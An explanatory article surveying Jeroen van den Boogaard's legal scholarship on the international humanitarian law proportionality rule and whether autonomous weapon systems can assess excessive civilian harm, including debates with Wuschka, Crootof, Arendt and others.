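# Jeroen van den Boogaard on Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons

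## The proportionality rule, autonomous weapons and the author

Jeroen van den Boogaard is a Dutch military lawyer who works on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Much of his writing concerns IHL's proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain. In 2015 he asked whether that rule is an obstacle to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He concluded that such weapons cannot make proportionality judgements on their own at the higher levels of military command.

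He came to the question as a practising lawyer. He had been a lawyer in the Royal Netherlands Army, head of the IHL department of the Netherlands Red Cross and a senior legal adviser at the Ministry of Defence, according to an early University of Amsterdam staff profile. When he defended his doctoral thesis on 2 October 2019, he was assistant professor of military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy and lecturer in IHL at the University of Amsterdam, according to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's notice, *PhD Defense Jeroen van den Boogaard* (2019). By the time his book came out in 2023, he was legal counsel for international law at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and still lecturing, according to the biography that the bookseller Abbey's provides with the book. He also took part in three expert groups that tried to clarify the proportionality rule, one run by the International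 Law Association, one jointly by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Laval University, and one by the London institute Chatham House.

The first of his main texts on the subject is the article *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). His thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (2019), covers the rule in general and discusses autonomous weapons only briefly. He reworked it into a book, *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2023). A 2021 book chapter and a 2024 essay, *Warning! Obstacles Ahead!*, discuss human control over these weapons and the United Nations talks on regulating them.

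### What the rule forbids

States first wrote the rule down in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack on a military target is unlawful if the deaths and injuries it is likely to cause among civilians, together with any damage to their property, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching it if it fails this test.

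In his thesis, van den Boogaard argues that proportionality is also a general principle that moderates the use of force throughout IHL. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein calls that idea "completely untenable". The dispute matters little for autonomous weapons because the debate about them is nearly always about the specific rule on civilian harm.

The harm on one side of that rule goes by the name of collateral damage: civilian deaths, injuries and damage that result from an attack on a military target. If the target itself is civilian, the attack is unlawful from the start and there is nothing to weigh. A well-known case shows how easily even judges can lose sight of this. In November 1993 a Bosnian Croat tank shelled the Old Bridge at Mostar until it fell. Bosniak troops used the bridge to supply their front line, and civilians cut off on the west bank used it to get food. A trial chamber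 of the Yugoslavia tribunal held, by a majority, that the effect on the civilians was disproportionate. Judge Antonetti dissented. If the bridge was a military objective, he wrote, it simply had to be destroyed, and he could not see how proportionality applied. Van den Boogaard replies that this is backwards, since the rule applies only where the target is a military objective. (The tribunal's appeals judges reversed the finding on the bridge in 2017.)

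The treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", but it does not restrict the civilian harm in this way. A commander therefore has to count all the collateral damage he can foresee, but may weigh only concrete and direct advantages against it.

An example from the thesis shows how restricted the concept of military advantage is. On 23 November 2010 North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed two civilians and two servicemen. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), who examined the attack, surmised that North Korea wanted to reassert control over the surrounding waters, to show its strength, and to knock out howitzers that stood outside their hardened positions after a drill. Knocking out the howitzers would be an ordinary military gain. Van den Boogaard doubts that the show of strength brought a direct gain on that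 particular day, because South Korea had held the same drill every year since 1974. He excludes any motive in North Korea's internal politics because a political advantage is not a military one.

Most of the difficulty lies in the remaining term, "excessive". The treaty gives no number, and lives and military gains have no common unit. Some readings are stricter than others. The American advocacy institute JINSA, in *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, argues that harm must exceed gain by much more than a slight margin. The ICRC's online casebook summarises the law as requiring attackers to hold back when the civilian loss "outweighs" the advantage, which on its face is a lower threshold than "excessive". Van den Boogaard insists that "excessive" does not mean "clearly excessive", which is the threshold for prosecuting a commander for a war crime. A commander can violate IHL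 without meeting that threshold. In close cases he would let the protection of civilians prevail, and he spends a chapter of the thesis arguing for this position.

### What a commander could expect

A commander must apply the proportionality rule before an attack and throughout it. Whether he complied depends on the civilian harm he could expect at the time, not on the number of dead afterwards. An attack may therefore have been lawful even if it killed many more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, or unlawful even if, by luck, it killed nobody.

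Van den Boogaard spells out the uncomfortable results of this. Soldiers do not breach the rule if they rely in good faith on faulty intelligence or enter a wrong coordinate by accident. They also do not breach it if their weapon malfunctions or the weather carries their bomb off course, so civilians bear the risk of all these accidents.

An attacker cannot, however, defend himself by saying that he personally expected no harm. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected given the information available at the time. In the Yeonpyeong case, the ICC prosecutor similarly asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" would have foreseen. North Korea had maps of the island and would have known how close the houses stood to the military positions. But the island measures 7.3 square kilometres, and its 1,361 civilians lived mostly in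 one area near the port, so many stray shells would land on empty ground or in the sea. The prosecutor reasoned that such a person would have expected some civilian casualties but not very many. The information was not enough to show that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

Van den Boogaard objects to the prosecutor's method. North Korea never answered the prosecutor's request for information, so nobody outside its army knew what its planners had expected. The prosecutor instead worked backward from how many shells hit what and how many people died. That may be a sufficient reason not to open a criminal case, but it cannot establish whether North Korea applied the rule or broke it, so in his view the question remains open.

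Governments keep their proportionality assessments secret because they do not want opponents to predict their operations or victims to use the assessments as evidence in compensation claims. Few judgements by real commanders are therefore available to compare with a machine's.

Even with full information, two reasonable commanders might disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive. Van den Boogaard describes a zone within which they may differ without violating the rule. The standard therefore excludes some decisions but doesn't determine a single right one.

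Proportionality is also part of a wider set of duties in Article 57, the precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

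These duties apply even when the harm would not be excessive. A commander who could destroy a depot at night, when the street beside it is empty, may not bomb it at noon merely because the noon attack would pass the proportionality test. The ICRC's casebook notes that the meaning of "feasible" remains disputed. What is feasible depends partly on how urgent it is to destroy the target.

### Weapons that select their own targets

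In April 2015 the Dutch government asked two of its advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the committee on public international law, for advice on autonomous weapons. Their report that October, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". The definition also requires that a human being first decided to deploy the weapon, knowing that nobody could stop the attack after launch.

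The councils' definition covers only weapons that leave the human out of the "loop", the process of selecting and engaging a target. It draws on a common division of weapons by the human's place in that loop. With a guided missile that a person has aimed at a particular target, the human is in the loop. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates picks out incoming missiles by itself, but an operator supervises it and can switch it off, so the human is on the loop. With the Israeli Harpy drone, the human is out of the loop. The drone flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks any enemy radar that meets its programmed criteria. Its operators do not know which radar it will hit and cannot call it back.

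In a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, van den Boogaard defines autonomous weapons more simply, as sophisticated systems that "can select and attack targets without further human intervention" once activated. He does not require that the attack be unstoppable, so the Goalkeeper arguably qualifies too. The 2015 article, however, treats the first "truly autonomous" weapons as still to come and concerns systems that use artificial intelligence, which the Harpy hardly needs to search for radar signals. Writers who claim that autonomous weapons can or cannot obey the law may therefore be talking about quite different machines.

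The human decision included in the councils' definition is more important for proportionality. The councils distinguish the narrow loop, in which the weapon finds and strikes a target, from a wider loop in which people set the objectives, choose the weapon, decide where and for how long to use it, and consider what may happen to civilians. People can control the wider loop even when they have no control over the narrow one. In the councils' view, the weapon carries out human rules in response to what its sensors detect and makes no decisions itself.

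A rifleman makes the decisive choice to use force as he fires, but the commander of an autonomous weapon makes it on activation, perhaps some time before any target has appeared. That commander has to know how likely the system is to misinterpret its sensor data and whether its settings allow attacks on false targets. Some uncertainty is tolerable where there are only military targets, but much less where civilians are present. A commander who deploys a weapon unsuited to the place can be held accountable.

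This fits the forward-looking half of the proportionality rule quite well, since the rule concerns expectations, but it fits the other half badly because the law also requires an attacker to break off if excessive harm becomes apparent. If nobody can recall the weapon, either it has to detect the change in circumstances itself or the commander has to limit its use so tightly that such a change is unlikely.

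### Three levels of command

Who makes the judgement also depends on rank. In his thesis, Van den Boogaard divides military command into three levels. Commanders decide incident by incident at the tactical level, plan and decide attack by attack at the operational level, and make decisions about the military campaign as a whole at the strategic level. NATO's division differs slightly, placing campaign planning at the operational level. One could add a political level above these three, but it falls outside IHL because it belongs to the law on whether a state may go to war.

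In an invented example, an army intends to drive its enemy out of a populated river valley. At the strategic level, the high command decides whether the campaign should go through the valley at all. It weighs what control of the valley would contribute to the campaign against the civilian losses expected from the whole undertaking.

The headquarters responsible for the valley works at the operational level, planning strikes on a radar station, a fuel depot and a bridge. Its staff know from testing that a certain share of their bombs will fail, and from experience that some of their intelligence will prove wrong. They can also foresee that without the bridge, ambulances will need an extra hour to reach the hospital. Van den Boogaard holds that the proportionality assessment at this level includes such foreseeable matters, including knock-on effects on the civilian population, though they mostly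 don't count in judging a single strike.

At the tactical level, a captain at the edge of a village sees an enemy tank between two houses and can call in an airstrike. The captain weighs the threat from the tank against the risk to people in and around the houses. The danger to the captain's own soldiers may count for more here than at headquarters, but only within limits, because the law expects combatants to accept some risk for the sake of civilians.

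An attacker must weigh military advantage and civilian harm at the same level. Destroying one air-defence battery can open the way for an entire campaign, and van den Boogaard allows a commander to count that strategic advantage. But the commander must then count the larger civilian harm as well, not only the few casualties of the single strike.

Few real assessments at the higher levels are public, and those that are public are incomplete. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British Ministry of Defence estimated from earlier air operations over the country that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. It expected another 200 to 2,000 civilian casualties if British troops had to fight in the streets of Basra. Van den Boogaard welcomes the attempt, but finds no military gain set against these figures in the inquiry's section on civilian casualties. He says an estimate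 of harm is worthless as a proportionality assessment if nobody relates it to a military gain.

Some states hold that the duty to assess proportionality extends down to the commander on the scene but not to the individual soldier. A government expert defended this view at the Quebec meeting in 2016, arguing that soldiers whose unit has orders to attack cannot make a separate assessment for every bullet. Van den Boogaard disagrees. He gives the example of a soldier clearing a house who finds an enemy fighter in a room with civilians. Before throwing a grenade, the soldier has to judge, alone and in a split second, whether the civilian deaths would be excessive.

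## The 2015 article: whether a machine can judge proportionality

*Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* was published in the Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies on 27 August 2015. Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes cited proportionality as an important obstacle to using them lawfully, and van den Boogaard examined whether it is one. He weighed aspects of the rule that count against the weapons and others that suggest civilians might be safer if armies used them. The abstract does not list these aspects. In it, he concludes that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionality assessments "on an operational or strategic level on their own", and that nobody should expect humans to disappear completely from the battlefield in the near future.

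Because of the words "on their own", the conclusion does not exclude a weapon that carries out an attack after people have assessed it. The conclusion also concerns only the two higher levels of command, and in it van den Boogaard neither claims nor rules out that a machine can judge proportionality at the tactical level.

### Considerations on both sides

Some of the considerations appear in a post that van den Boogaard wrote for Opinio Juris seven months later, on the occasion of an expert meeting on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2016) held the meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, on 15 and 16 March, with representatives of 20 states.

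To attack an object lawfully, an attacker has to know what military advantage its destruction would bring. Van den Boogaard thought that complex algorithms might come to identify this reliably. Computers, data storage and communications had advanced exponentially, and he saw no reason why self-adapting weapons would not do the same. If algorithms can make this judgment, IHL seems to be no obstacle to using such weapons beneath the surface of the high seas, where there are no civilians. Where civilians may be present, the system must also weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage.

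In the first of these steps, van den Boogaard concedes more than his 2015 conclusion suggests. He describes a machine that assesses what destroying a target would contribute to "the military advantage of an operation", which is a question for the operational level. He apparently thought that software might one day handle this half of the proportionality assessment even at that level. He expresses no similar optimism in the post about weighing the advantage against civilian harm.

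He also mentions two difficulties. It was unclear whether an autonomous weapon could verify that its target is a military objective, as the precautions in attack require. And a weapon that learns from earlier operations may become more effective, but people fear that it will choose its targets unpredictably. A commander would then be unable to foresee the civilian harm from its attacks.

A machine, however, has no life of its own to protect. Sebastian Wuschka, a lawyer in Hamburg, discussed this in *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. In air warfare, he noted, states and courts have rejected a strictly objective standard for judging attacks because it would burden pilots too heavily and expose them to more danger. He argued that a machine should not enjoy the same privileges as a human and should be held at least to the reasonable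 commander standard.

Van den Boogaard's account of the tactical level supports the same conclusion, since he lets a commander consider the survival of a surrounded unit. If the unit consists of machines, that reason for accepting more civilian harm disappears, and the machines could hold their fire until they have a better view. The benefit is smaller if nearby soldiers depend on the machines for protection.

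### Why the level of command matters

Van den Boogaard's 2019 thesis explains most fully how an operation differs from a single strike, in a passage about human commanders. He does not discuss machines there, so the explanation below of why a machine would have more trouble with an operation extends his reasoning.

Van den Boogaard gives the example of an enemy tank in a village that the attacking army has no plan to capture. The tank is likely to threaten the army's troops soon, which makes it a military objective, and the army considers a precision airstrike. The airstrike is the whole operation, so the commander weighs only the destruction of the tank against the civilian harm from that strike.

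Suppose the army decides to take the village after all, and the tank becomes one target among many. The plan calls for 40 bombs, each with a 5 percent chance of malfunctioning. A malfunction was unlikely in the single airstrike, and van den Boogaard would normally leave it out of the assessment. With 40 bombs, the staff should expect about two malfunctions, and the chance of at least one is 87 percent, so the assessment has to include them.

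The staff must also allow for bad intelligence. They may have chosen one of their targets, a supposed command post in the town hall, because of a rumour. If the rumour is false, bombing the town hall brings no military advantage. This possibility makes the operation's expected advantage less certain, and the staff have to take that into account when weighing it against the danger to the villagers. Finally, they must consider knock-on effects. Van den Boogaard includes environmental damage and mental harm to the population, provided that the staff can foresee them from reliable reports, past experience and whatever research is feasible.

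A machine should be able to account for failure rates fairly easily. The other factors are harder to assess because most of the necessary information is not available where the weapon is. A drone above the village may recognise the tank and count the people in the street, but its camera cannot show whether an informant lied, how long the village will be without water, or whether headquarters still wants the village. People could send the drone all this information, but it would then depend on their work and no longer be making the assessment on its own.

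Part of the 2015 conclusion therefore depends on the weapon's place in a military organisation, and better artificial intelligence alone would not overturn that part. Planning software at headquarters could have access to much more of the information, but it does not select and attack targets itself, and an officer can still read its output before anyone launches an attack.

At the strategic level, even complete figures may not be enough to judge proportionality. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing campaign during the Kosovo crisis of 1999. It counted 10,484 strike sorties, 23,614 munitions and about 500 civilian deaths, and found that these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard points out that the committee never explained what standard it used. The ratio of about one death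 for every 47 munitions is easy to compute, but he rejects this kind of comparison as a proportionality assessment because the number of bombs dropped measures neither the expected harm nor the expected advantage.

It is sometimes unclear what belongs in the comparison. The British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq took into account how many people would suffer if Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Van den Boogaard finds it difficult to say how far preventing future victims could count as a "concrete and direct military advantage". A machine that assessed a whole campaign would need an answer to this legal question before it could calculate, and lawyers have not agreed on one.

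### The pocket calculator

On the last page of the 2015 article, van den Boogaard wrote that an autonomous weapon is really only a very sophisticated "pocket-calculator", a comparison he borrowed from Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch scholar of IHL, and used again in the thesis. He found it questionable "whether we should trust" such a weapon to decide by itself whether harm to civilians is excessive.

The remark can mean that machines lack the ability. A calculator processes the numbers it is given without understanding what they stand for, so it cannot judge whether twelve deaths are too many for a bridge. This was a fair description of software in 2015. Even the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), who defended the lawful use of such weapons in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality*, agreed that artificial intelligence was "not now capable of human-like reasoning". Although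 the remark was repeated in 2019, it is a judgement about the technology of its time, and only tests on current systems can show how much of it still holds.

The remark can also mean that people should not hand over the decision, however able the machine becomes. One reason is accountability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states negotiating over these weapons at the United Nations have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Even if a machine always gave the right answer, a court could not try it.

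Another reason for distrust lies somewhere between the two. To show that a machine judges proportionality well, its developers would need cases with known answers, but armies keep their assessments secret, and reasonable commanders may disagree about the same attack. A developer could show that a machine rejects obviously excessive attacks and accepts obviously harmless ones, but would have much less evidence about the cases in between. The machine might therefore judge proportionality well without anyone being able to know it.

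Van den Boogaard may have doubted that a machine could judge proportionality, or he may have objected to delegating that judgment at all. A sufficiently good machine would resolve the first objection but not the second. His wording, "whether we should trust", fits the objection to delegation better, while the comparison with a calculator suggests that he doubted the machine's ability.

### Weapon or commander?

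In the spring of 2015, a few months before the article appeared, three lawyers argued on Völkerrechtsblog about whether the proportionality rule makes autonomous weapons unlawful. Wuschka began on 13 April. He considered and rejected three ways to program a machine to judge proportionality.

Programmers cannot foresee every situation that might arise in war. They could give each type of target a value and fix the number of civilian casualties acceptable for it, but Wuschka objected that a target's value depends on circumstances. A high-ranking leader may be worth more than another soldier, and the state of the whole conflict affects the value of both. This resembles van den Boogaard's point about the higher levels of command, though Wuschka also applies it to the machine's individual strikes.

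The third proposal was to let the machine choose at random among the options left open by its rules of engagement, which are its orders on when to use force. Its supporters reason that human commanders also differ arbitrarily, depending on their backgrounds. Wuschka thought random choice was incompatible with the human right not to be killed arbitrarily. He added that human commanders use their conscience where the rules leave them a choice. He relied on the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war that appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience where no written rule applies. He concluded that nobody can legally entrust proportionality assessments to autonomous systems.

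Crootof replied two days later that this conclusion, even if correct, does not make the weapons unlawful. Crootof argued that the law does not require a weapon to assess anything, and that the reasonable commander standard applies to the human who decides to deploy it. Crootof also said that autonomous weapons already existed. More than thirty states had or were developing weapons that could select and engage targets independently, though people supervised the great majority of them.

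Crootof gave two examples of lawful use. South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot that watches the border with the North, allegedly has an autonomous mode, but its operators reportedly have it check with a human before it fires. The Harpy chooses its own target, but its commander knows that it will attack only radars, in a certain area and for a limited time, so the commander can assess proportionality before launch.

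This argument applies only if the commander first determines that every action the weapon might take within the set area and time would comply with the rule. That may be easy over an isolated radar site. But suppose the commander sends a drone to search the village for tanks for six hours, and in the fourth hour several families take shelter in the house beside the tank. Under Crootof's condition, the launch was lawful only if even a strike at that moment would have been proportionate, and a strike on one tank may well not be. The commander would have to cut the flight to a few minutes, keep a supervisor in contact with the drone, or use something else. Crootof likewise advises against long-range unsupervised missions in unknown territory.

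This is consistent with van den Boogaard's conclusion about the operational and strategic levels, since Crootof also leaves the assessment to people. But Crootof assumes that only the commander who authorises an attack has to assess proportionality, while van den Boogaard holds that a soldier about to throw a grenade into a room with civilians must do so too. If he is right, an army that replaces the soldier with a machine loses a judgement that the law requires just before the attack, even if the machine is legally just a weapon, like the grenade.

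On 27 May Rieke Arendt, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Potsdam, answered both of them in a second post, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). Arendt distinguished automated systems, which always give the same response to the same input, from autonomous systems, which have some discretion and so might respond to the same input in several ways. The Harpy attacks when it detects a radar that meets its criteria, and it cannot decide to wait for the second or third one. By this test neither the Harpy nor the SGR-A1 is autonomous, so Crootof's examples are not evidence about autonomous weapons.

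The definition changes who has to make the assessment. Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a machine has discretion over its targets, Arendt reasoned, it decides upon the attack and must make the final proportionality assessment. Arendt divided this assessment into two steps. The first, estimating the military advantage and the civilian harm, seemed manageable because armies already used programs that simulate the effects of an attack. Programmers could also assign values in advance to likely targets and to vulnerable places such as schools. But nobody had found a way to quantify the second step, weighing the advantage against the harm.

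Arendt nevertheless did not conclude that the weapons are unlawful. A machine that cannot weigh civilian harm could refrain from attacks that require weighing and attack only where harm to civilians is unlikely. This comes close to van den Boogaard's example of the high seas, but Arendt leaves it to the machine to establish, with its simulation programs, that a particular attack is harmless to civilians. That is already demanding in a village, where a machine that misses a family in a cellar will treat the attack as one that needs no weighing.

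Crootof has the better argument on this question. The weakest point in Arendt's reply is that it transfers the assessment to the machine. Arendt adds that the machine does not become a combatant and that the law only defines the standard it has to meet. But someone must be responsible for meeting that standard, and a machine cannot bear a legal duty. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a later article on the habit of treating such weapons as if they were human, makes the same point: "The machine does not become a commander." The Dutch researcher Mark Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, likewise argued that machines do not have to be able to make proportionality calculations.

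Arendt is right, though, that discretion makes a difference. The more freedom a machine has to choose, the less its commander can know at launch about the attacks it will make, and the harder it is to satisfy Crootof's condition. Outsiders cannot easily establish how many weapons have such discretion. Heller (2023) notes that militaries have long used autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, but that it was unclear whether the Lancet and Punisher drones in the war in Ukraine had ever operated fully autonomously. A human normally supervised their missions.

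### Whether the law should change

All these writers ask what existing law requires of the weapons or their users. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), Craig Martin asks whether the law itself needs changing. States had reached an impasse in the United Nations talks, and Martin thought they were unlikely to prohibit the development and use of these weapons. If the weapons were coming and might not always comply with IHL, lawyers needed to work out how to adapt IHL to them.

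Martin's view of the machines' ability is more qualified than the comparison with a pocket calculator. Because proportionality demands "complex, contextual, and sophisticated judgment" and weapons run by artificial intelligence have certain weaknesses, Martin concludes that they would probably struggle to apply the principle reliably and predictably in certain operational contexts. They might still manage in others. This conclusion also shifts attention to whether a machine can make correct assessments consistently, rather than whether it can ever make one, which is closer to what a commander needs to know before activating it.

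The Völkerrechtsblog exchange gives some support to the case for new rules. Crootof and Arendt read the same treaty, but one left the assessment with the commander and the other assigned it to the machine. A rule specifying who must assess an attack, and when, would settle their dispute without defining "excessive".

In his thesis, van den Boogaard tries out a different wording of the proportionality rule, but he warns that negotiations might produce a rule that is less useful to armies and protects civilians less than the present one. His warning concerns the general rule, which applies to every weapon. Martin proposes adjustments to govern autonomous weapons, and states could in principle adopt such rules without changing the wording of Additional Protocol I.

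## The 2019 thesis: how to weigh civilian harm, and whether software could do it

In chapter 14 of his thesis, van den Boogaard explains how he thinks a commander should decide whether expected civilian harm is excessive under the proportionality rule. The commander assesses the expected harm and the anticipated military advantage, gives each a value, compares the two, and launches, postpones or cancels the attack. He does not think one formula can fit every situation, but he expects a checklist to help commanders during battle.

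### Five grades and a matrix

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so van den Boogaard proposes grading both on the same scale: marginal, minor, medium, major and massive. Earlier writers had suggested three grades, which he considers too few for the variety of real combat. One of these writers, J.D. Wright, thought armies could attach numbers to the grades, so that two to four civilian casualties might count as moderate and five or more as substantial. Van den Boogaard thinks sophisticated armed forces could do this because they already use expected civilian casualties to decide when a more senior officer must approve an attack.

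Military advantage is harder to grade because it depends so much on circumstances. One published proposal awards points for factors such as the target's importance to each side and its distance. Van den Boogaard thinks such a method may be possible, but only for armies with large planning staffs, and those armies would keep it secret. It would be useless in a fast-moving fight. Even where it works, he wants it to guide commanders and not to authorise attacks.

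He then arranges the grades in a matrix, with a diagonal line where harm and advantage balance. The cells below follow from his description.

| Civilian harm | Marginal advantage | Minor advantage | Medium advantage | Major advantage | Massive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Excessive | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Minor | Excessive | Close case | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
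| Medium | Excessive | Excessive | Close case | Permitted | Permitted |
| Major | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Close case | Permitted |
| Massive | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Close case |

The diagonal represents a zone in which reasonable commanders may disagree. Van den Boogaard does not say how wide this zone is, so an attack one cell away from the diagonal may also be a close case.

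The top left cell, where both harm and advantage are marginal, is an exception to the pattern. Van den Boogaard concludes that the attack must not go ahead, because so small an advantage is unlikely to be "concrete and direct", as the treaty requires. This confuses the size of an advantage with its certainty. Destroying one supply truck, for example, brings a small but quite concrete advantage. His conclusion is easier to defend as a way of protecting civilians than as a reading of the treaty's wording.

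At the other end of the scale, the treaty bans some attacks outright. An attacker may not use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit, or bomb a town as if several separate military targets in it were one. Van den Boogaard treats these bans as guidance on what is excessive, since the bombing of cities in the Second World War had shown how much civilian harm such attacks cause.

The Polish philosopher Maciek Zając, in an article on autonomous weapons, objects to grading in general. He argues that Wright's three grades only move the vagueness, because people who used to argue about "excessive" will now argue about "moderate" and "substantial" (Zając 2023). The same is true of five grades. But a commander who uses grades must at least state separate estimates of the civilian harm and the military advantage, so another officer can question one estimate without reopening the whole decision.

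### The chance of success

Van den Boogaard adds a third factor, the probability that the attack will go as planned. Suppose an army wants to kill a high-ranking enemy commander. Success would bring a major advantage, and the expected civilian harm is medium, so the matrix permits the strike. But if the chance of success is very small, he considers the harm excessive.

One of his examples is the 50 airstrikes that the United States carried out in 2003 against Saddam Hussein and other high-value targets. According to Marc Garlasco, who had been in charge of high-value targeting, the strikes killed a "couple of hundred" civilians and none of the intended targets. The planners knew that their information was very unreliable.

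A manual on air and missile warfare treats a result as expected if it is more likely than not. Van den Boogaard finds that too lax and wants commanders to be "pretty sure" or "very confident" of the result. If they are less sure, they may accept far less civilian harm than in an attack that is almost certain to succeed.

The Chatham House project on proportionality, in which he took part, reached a different conclusion. Its final report includes likelihood in the weight given to the harm and to the advantage, so it needs no third factor. For the strike on the enemy commander, both methods give the same answer. The bomb will probably kill the neighbours whether or not the commander is at home, so a small chance of finding him there reduces the advantage but not the harm.

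The methods can give different results when success and harm depend on the same event, as with a missile that usually fails to explode. A dud destroys nothing and kills nobody, so the low probability of an explosion reduces the expected harm and the expected advantage by the same proportion, and the balance between them stays the same. The attack could still be lawful under the Chatham House method, but low confidence would count against it under a method that assesses confidence separately. The Chatham House method is simpler, and one of van den Boogaard's arguments supports it. He says an attack with very little chance of success does not offer a "concrete and direct" advantage, which makes probability part of the advantage.

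### Close cases

The ordinary meaning of "excessive" favours the attacker. Van den Boogaard quotes a dictionary that defines it as "greater than what is normal or necessary", and by that definition civilian harm that equals the military advantage is not excessive. He still holds that a commander who judges the two to be equal should cancel or postpone the attack.

He gives six reasons, three of them from the text of Additional Protocol I. First, the rule appears in the parts of the treaty that protect the civilian population, which indicates its purpose. Second, only the military advantage has to be "concrete and direct". Third, Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and he uses this requirement to help interpret the rule, which is imprecise.

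He also relies on the Martens Clause and on the general principle of proportionality that he finds throughout IHL. These are his weakest reasons. He concedes that the scope of the clause is disputed, and anyone who agrees with Dinstein that no such principle exists will reject the second reason.

His last reason is fairness. The rule leaves civilians to bear the risk of accidents, so he thinks they should get the benefit of the doubt in return. He admits in a footnote that this applies less to sophisticated armies, which already plan for the worst case for civilians.

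The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt interprets the rule differently, as barring an attack only if there is "no proportionality at all" between what the attacker hopes to gain and the harm that civilians are likely to suffer. He rejects the image of a scale that tips at the slightest difference, because nobody can measure harm and advantage so precisely. That is a good argument against fine comparisons, but it does not show whether doubt should count against the attacker or the civilians when a commander cannot tell which is greater. Van den Boogaard thinks it should count against the attacker. The legal philosopher Adil Haque goes further on ethical grounds and, as Zając reports, holds that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

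Van den Boogaard's preference for civilians is hard to reconcile with his zone of reasonable disagreement. A commander who judges harm and advantage to be equal and attacks anyway has decided wrongly according to the preference, but he may have broken no rule if his decision falls within the zone. One could reconcile the two by treating the preference as advice to the commander before the attack and the zone as a limit on those who judge him afterwards, but the thesis does not draw that distinction.

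Van den Boogaard tries out an alternative wording of the rule that would build in the preference. It prohibits attacks expected to kill or injure civilians unless military necessity "imperatively requires" them and the advantage would "clearly justify" the loss. A weaker version covers damage to ordinary civilian property, and both versions require commanders to consider the probability of success. He doubts that states would accept the new wording.

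The subtitle of his 2023 book, *Refocusing the Balance in Practice*, recalls the thesis chapter's "plea for tilting the balance towards humanity", which suggests that he still favoured civilians in close cases. The subtitle is not evidence that he kept the five grades or the separate probability factor, so the thesis is the source for both.

### A survey, extended by software

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* describes the weighing of harm and advantage as not necessarily suited to empirical analysis. Van den Boogaard objects that the manual gives no reason for this, and he proposes a large survey. Researchers would describe attacks to military operators and civilians, varying the figures between an obviously lawful attack and an obviously unlawful one, and ask where they would draw the line. The researchers could then look for an average norm in the answers.

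AI software would then run endless slight variations on the survey's scenarios, producing algorithms that planners and commanders could use as an aid. He hopes this would narrow the grey area between excessive and acceptable harm. But he thinks the rule is unlikely ever to become objective, and he repeats his doubt about trusting a weapon to decide by itself. Earlier in the chapter, he writes that even a survey of many experienced commanders would not reveal how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth.

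It matters whom the researchers ask, because the legal test refers to a reasonable commander. Civilians' answers are better evidence of what the public will tolerate than of what the law allows. The political scientist Janine Dill had already run an online survey on proportionality. Three military law experts criticised it in an article subtitled "Whither the Reasonable Commander?", and Dill replied with an article on why "we should care about what civilians think".

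Another problem is that the software's variations contain no new human judgements. A program can plausibly fill in the cases between an attack that kills two civilians and one that kills ten if respondents agree about both. If they disagree, it can only average their answers, and a commander who sees only the average will not know how much they disagreed. Such a tool would be more useful if it also reported the spread of answers.

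Zając cites the 2015 article several times and notes that van den Boogaard had already considered in it whether a machine could learn to imitate human proportionality judgements. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could yet supply enough correctly solved cases to train such a machine.

### Deciding before launch

Other writers propose that people make the judgement in advance and a machine apply it. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), Elliot Winter, then at Newcastle Law School, bases such a scheme on Jeremy Bentham's view that an action is right if it produces more pleasure than pain. Winter argues that proportionality works the same way, with military gain in place of pleasure and civilian harm in place of pain.

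Winter expresses military advantage as lives saved and injuries prevented so that it can be compared with civilian harm. Bentham's measures, such as the intensity, duration and certainty of an effect and the number of people affected, help set the values. Policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would set them calmly before deployment. Winter points out that governments already put a price on life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 9.6 million dollars when assessing safety measures.

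Winter gives a "tentative 'yes'" to whether machines could comply, but this depends on converting military gains into lives saved. Zając observes that commanders can rarely estimate how many people an attack will save. Winter also wants to count all gains and all harms, whereas the treaty counts only concrete and direct advantages.

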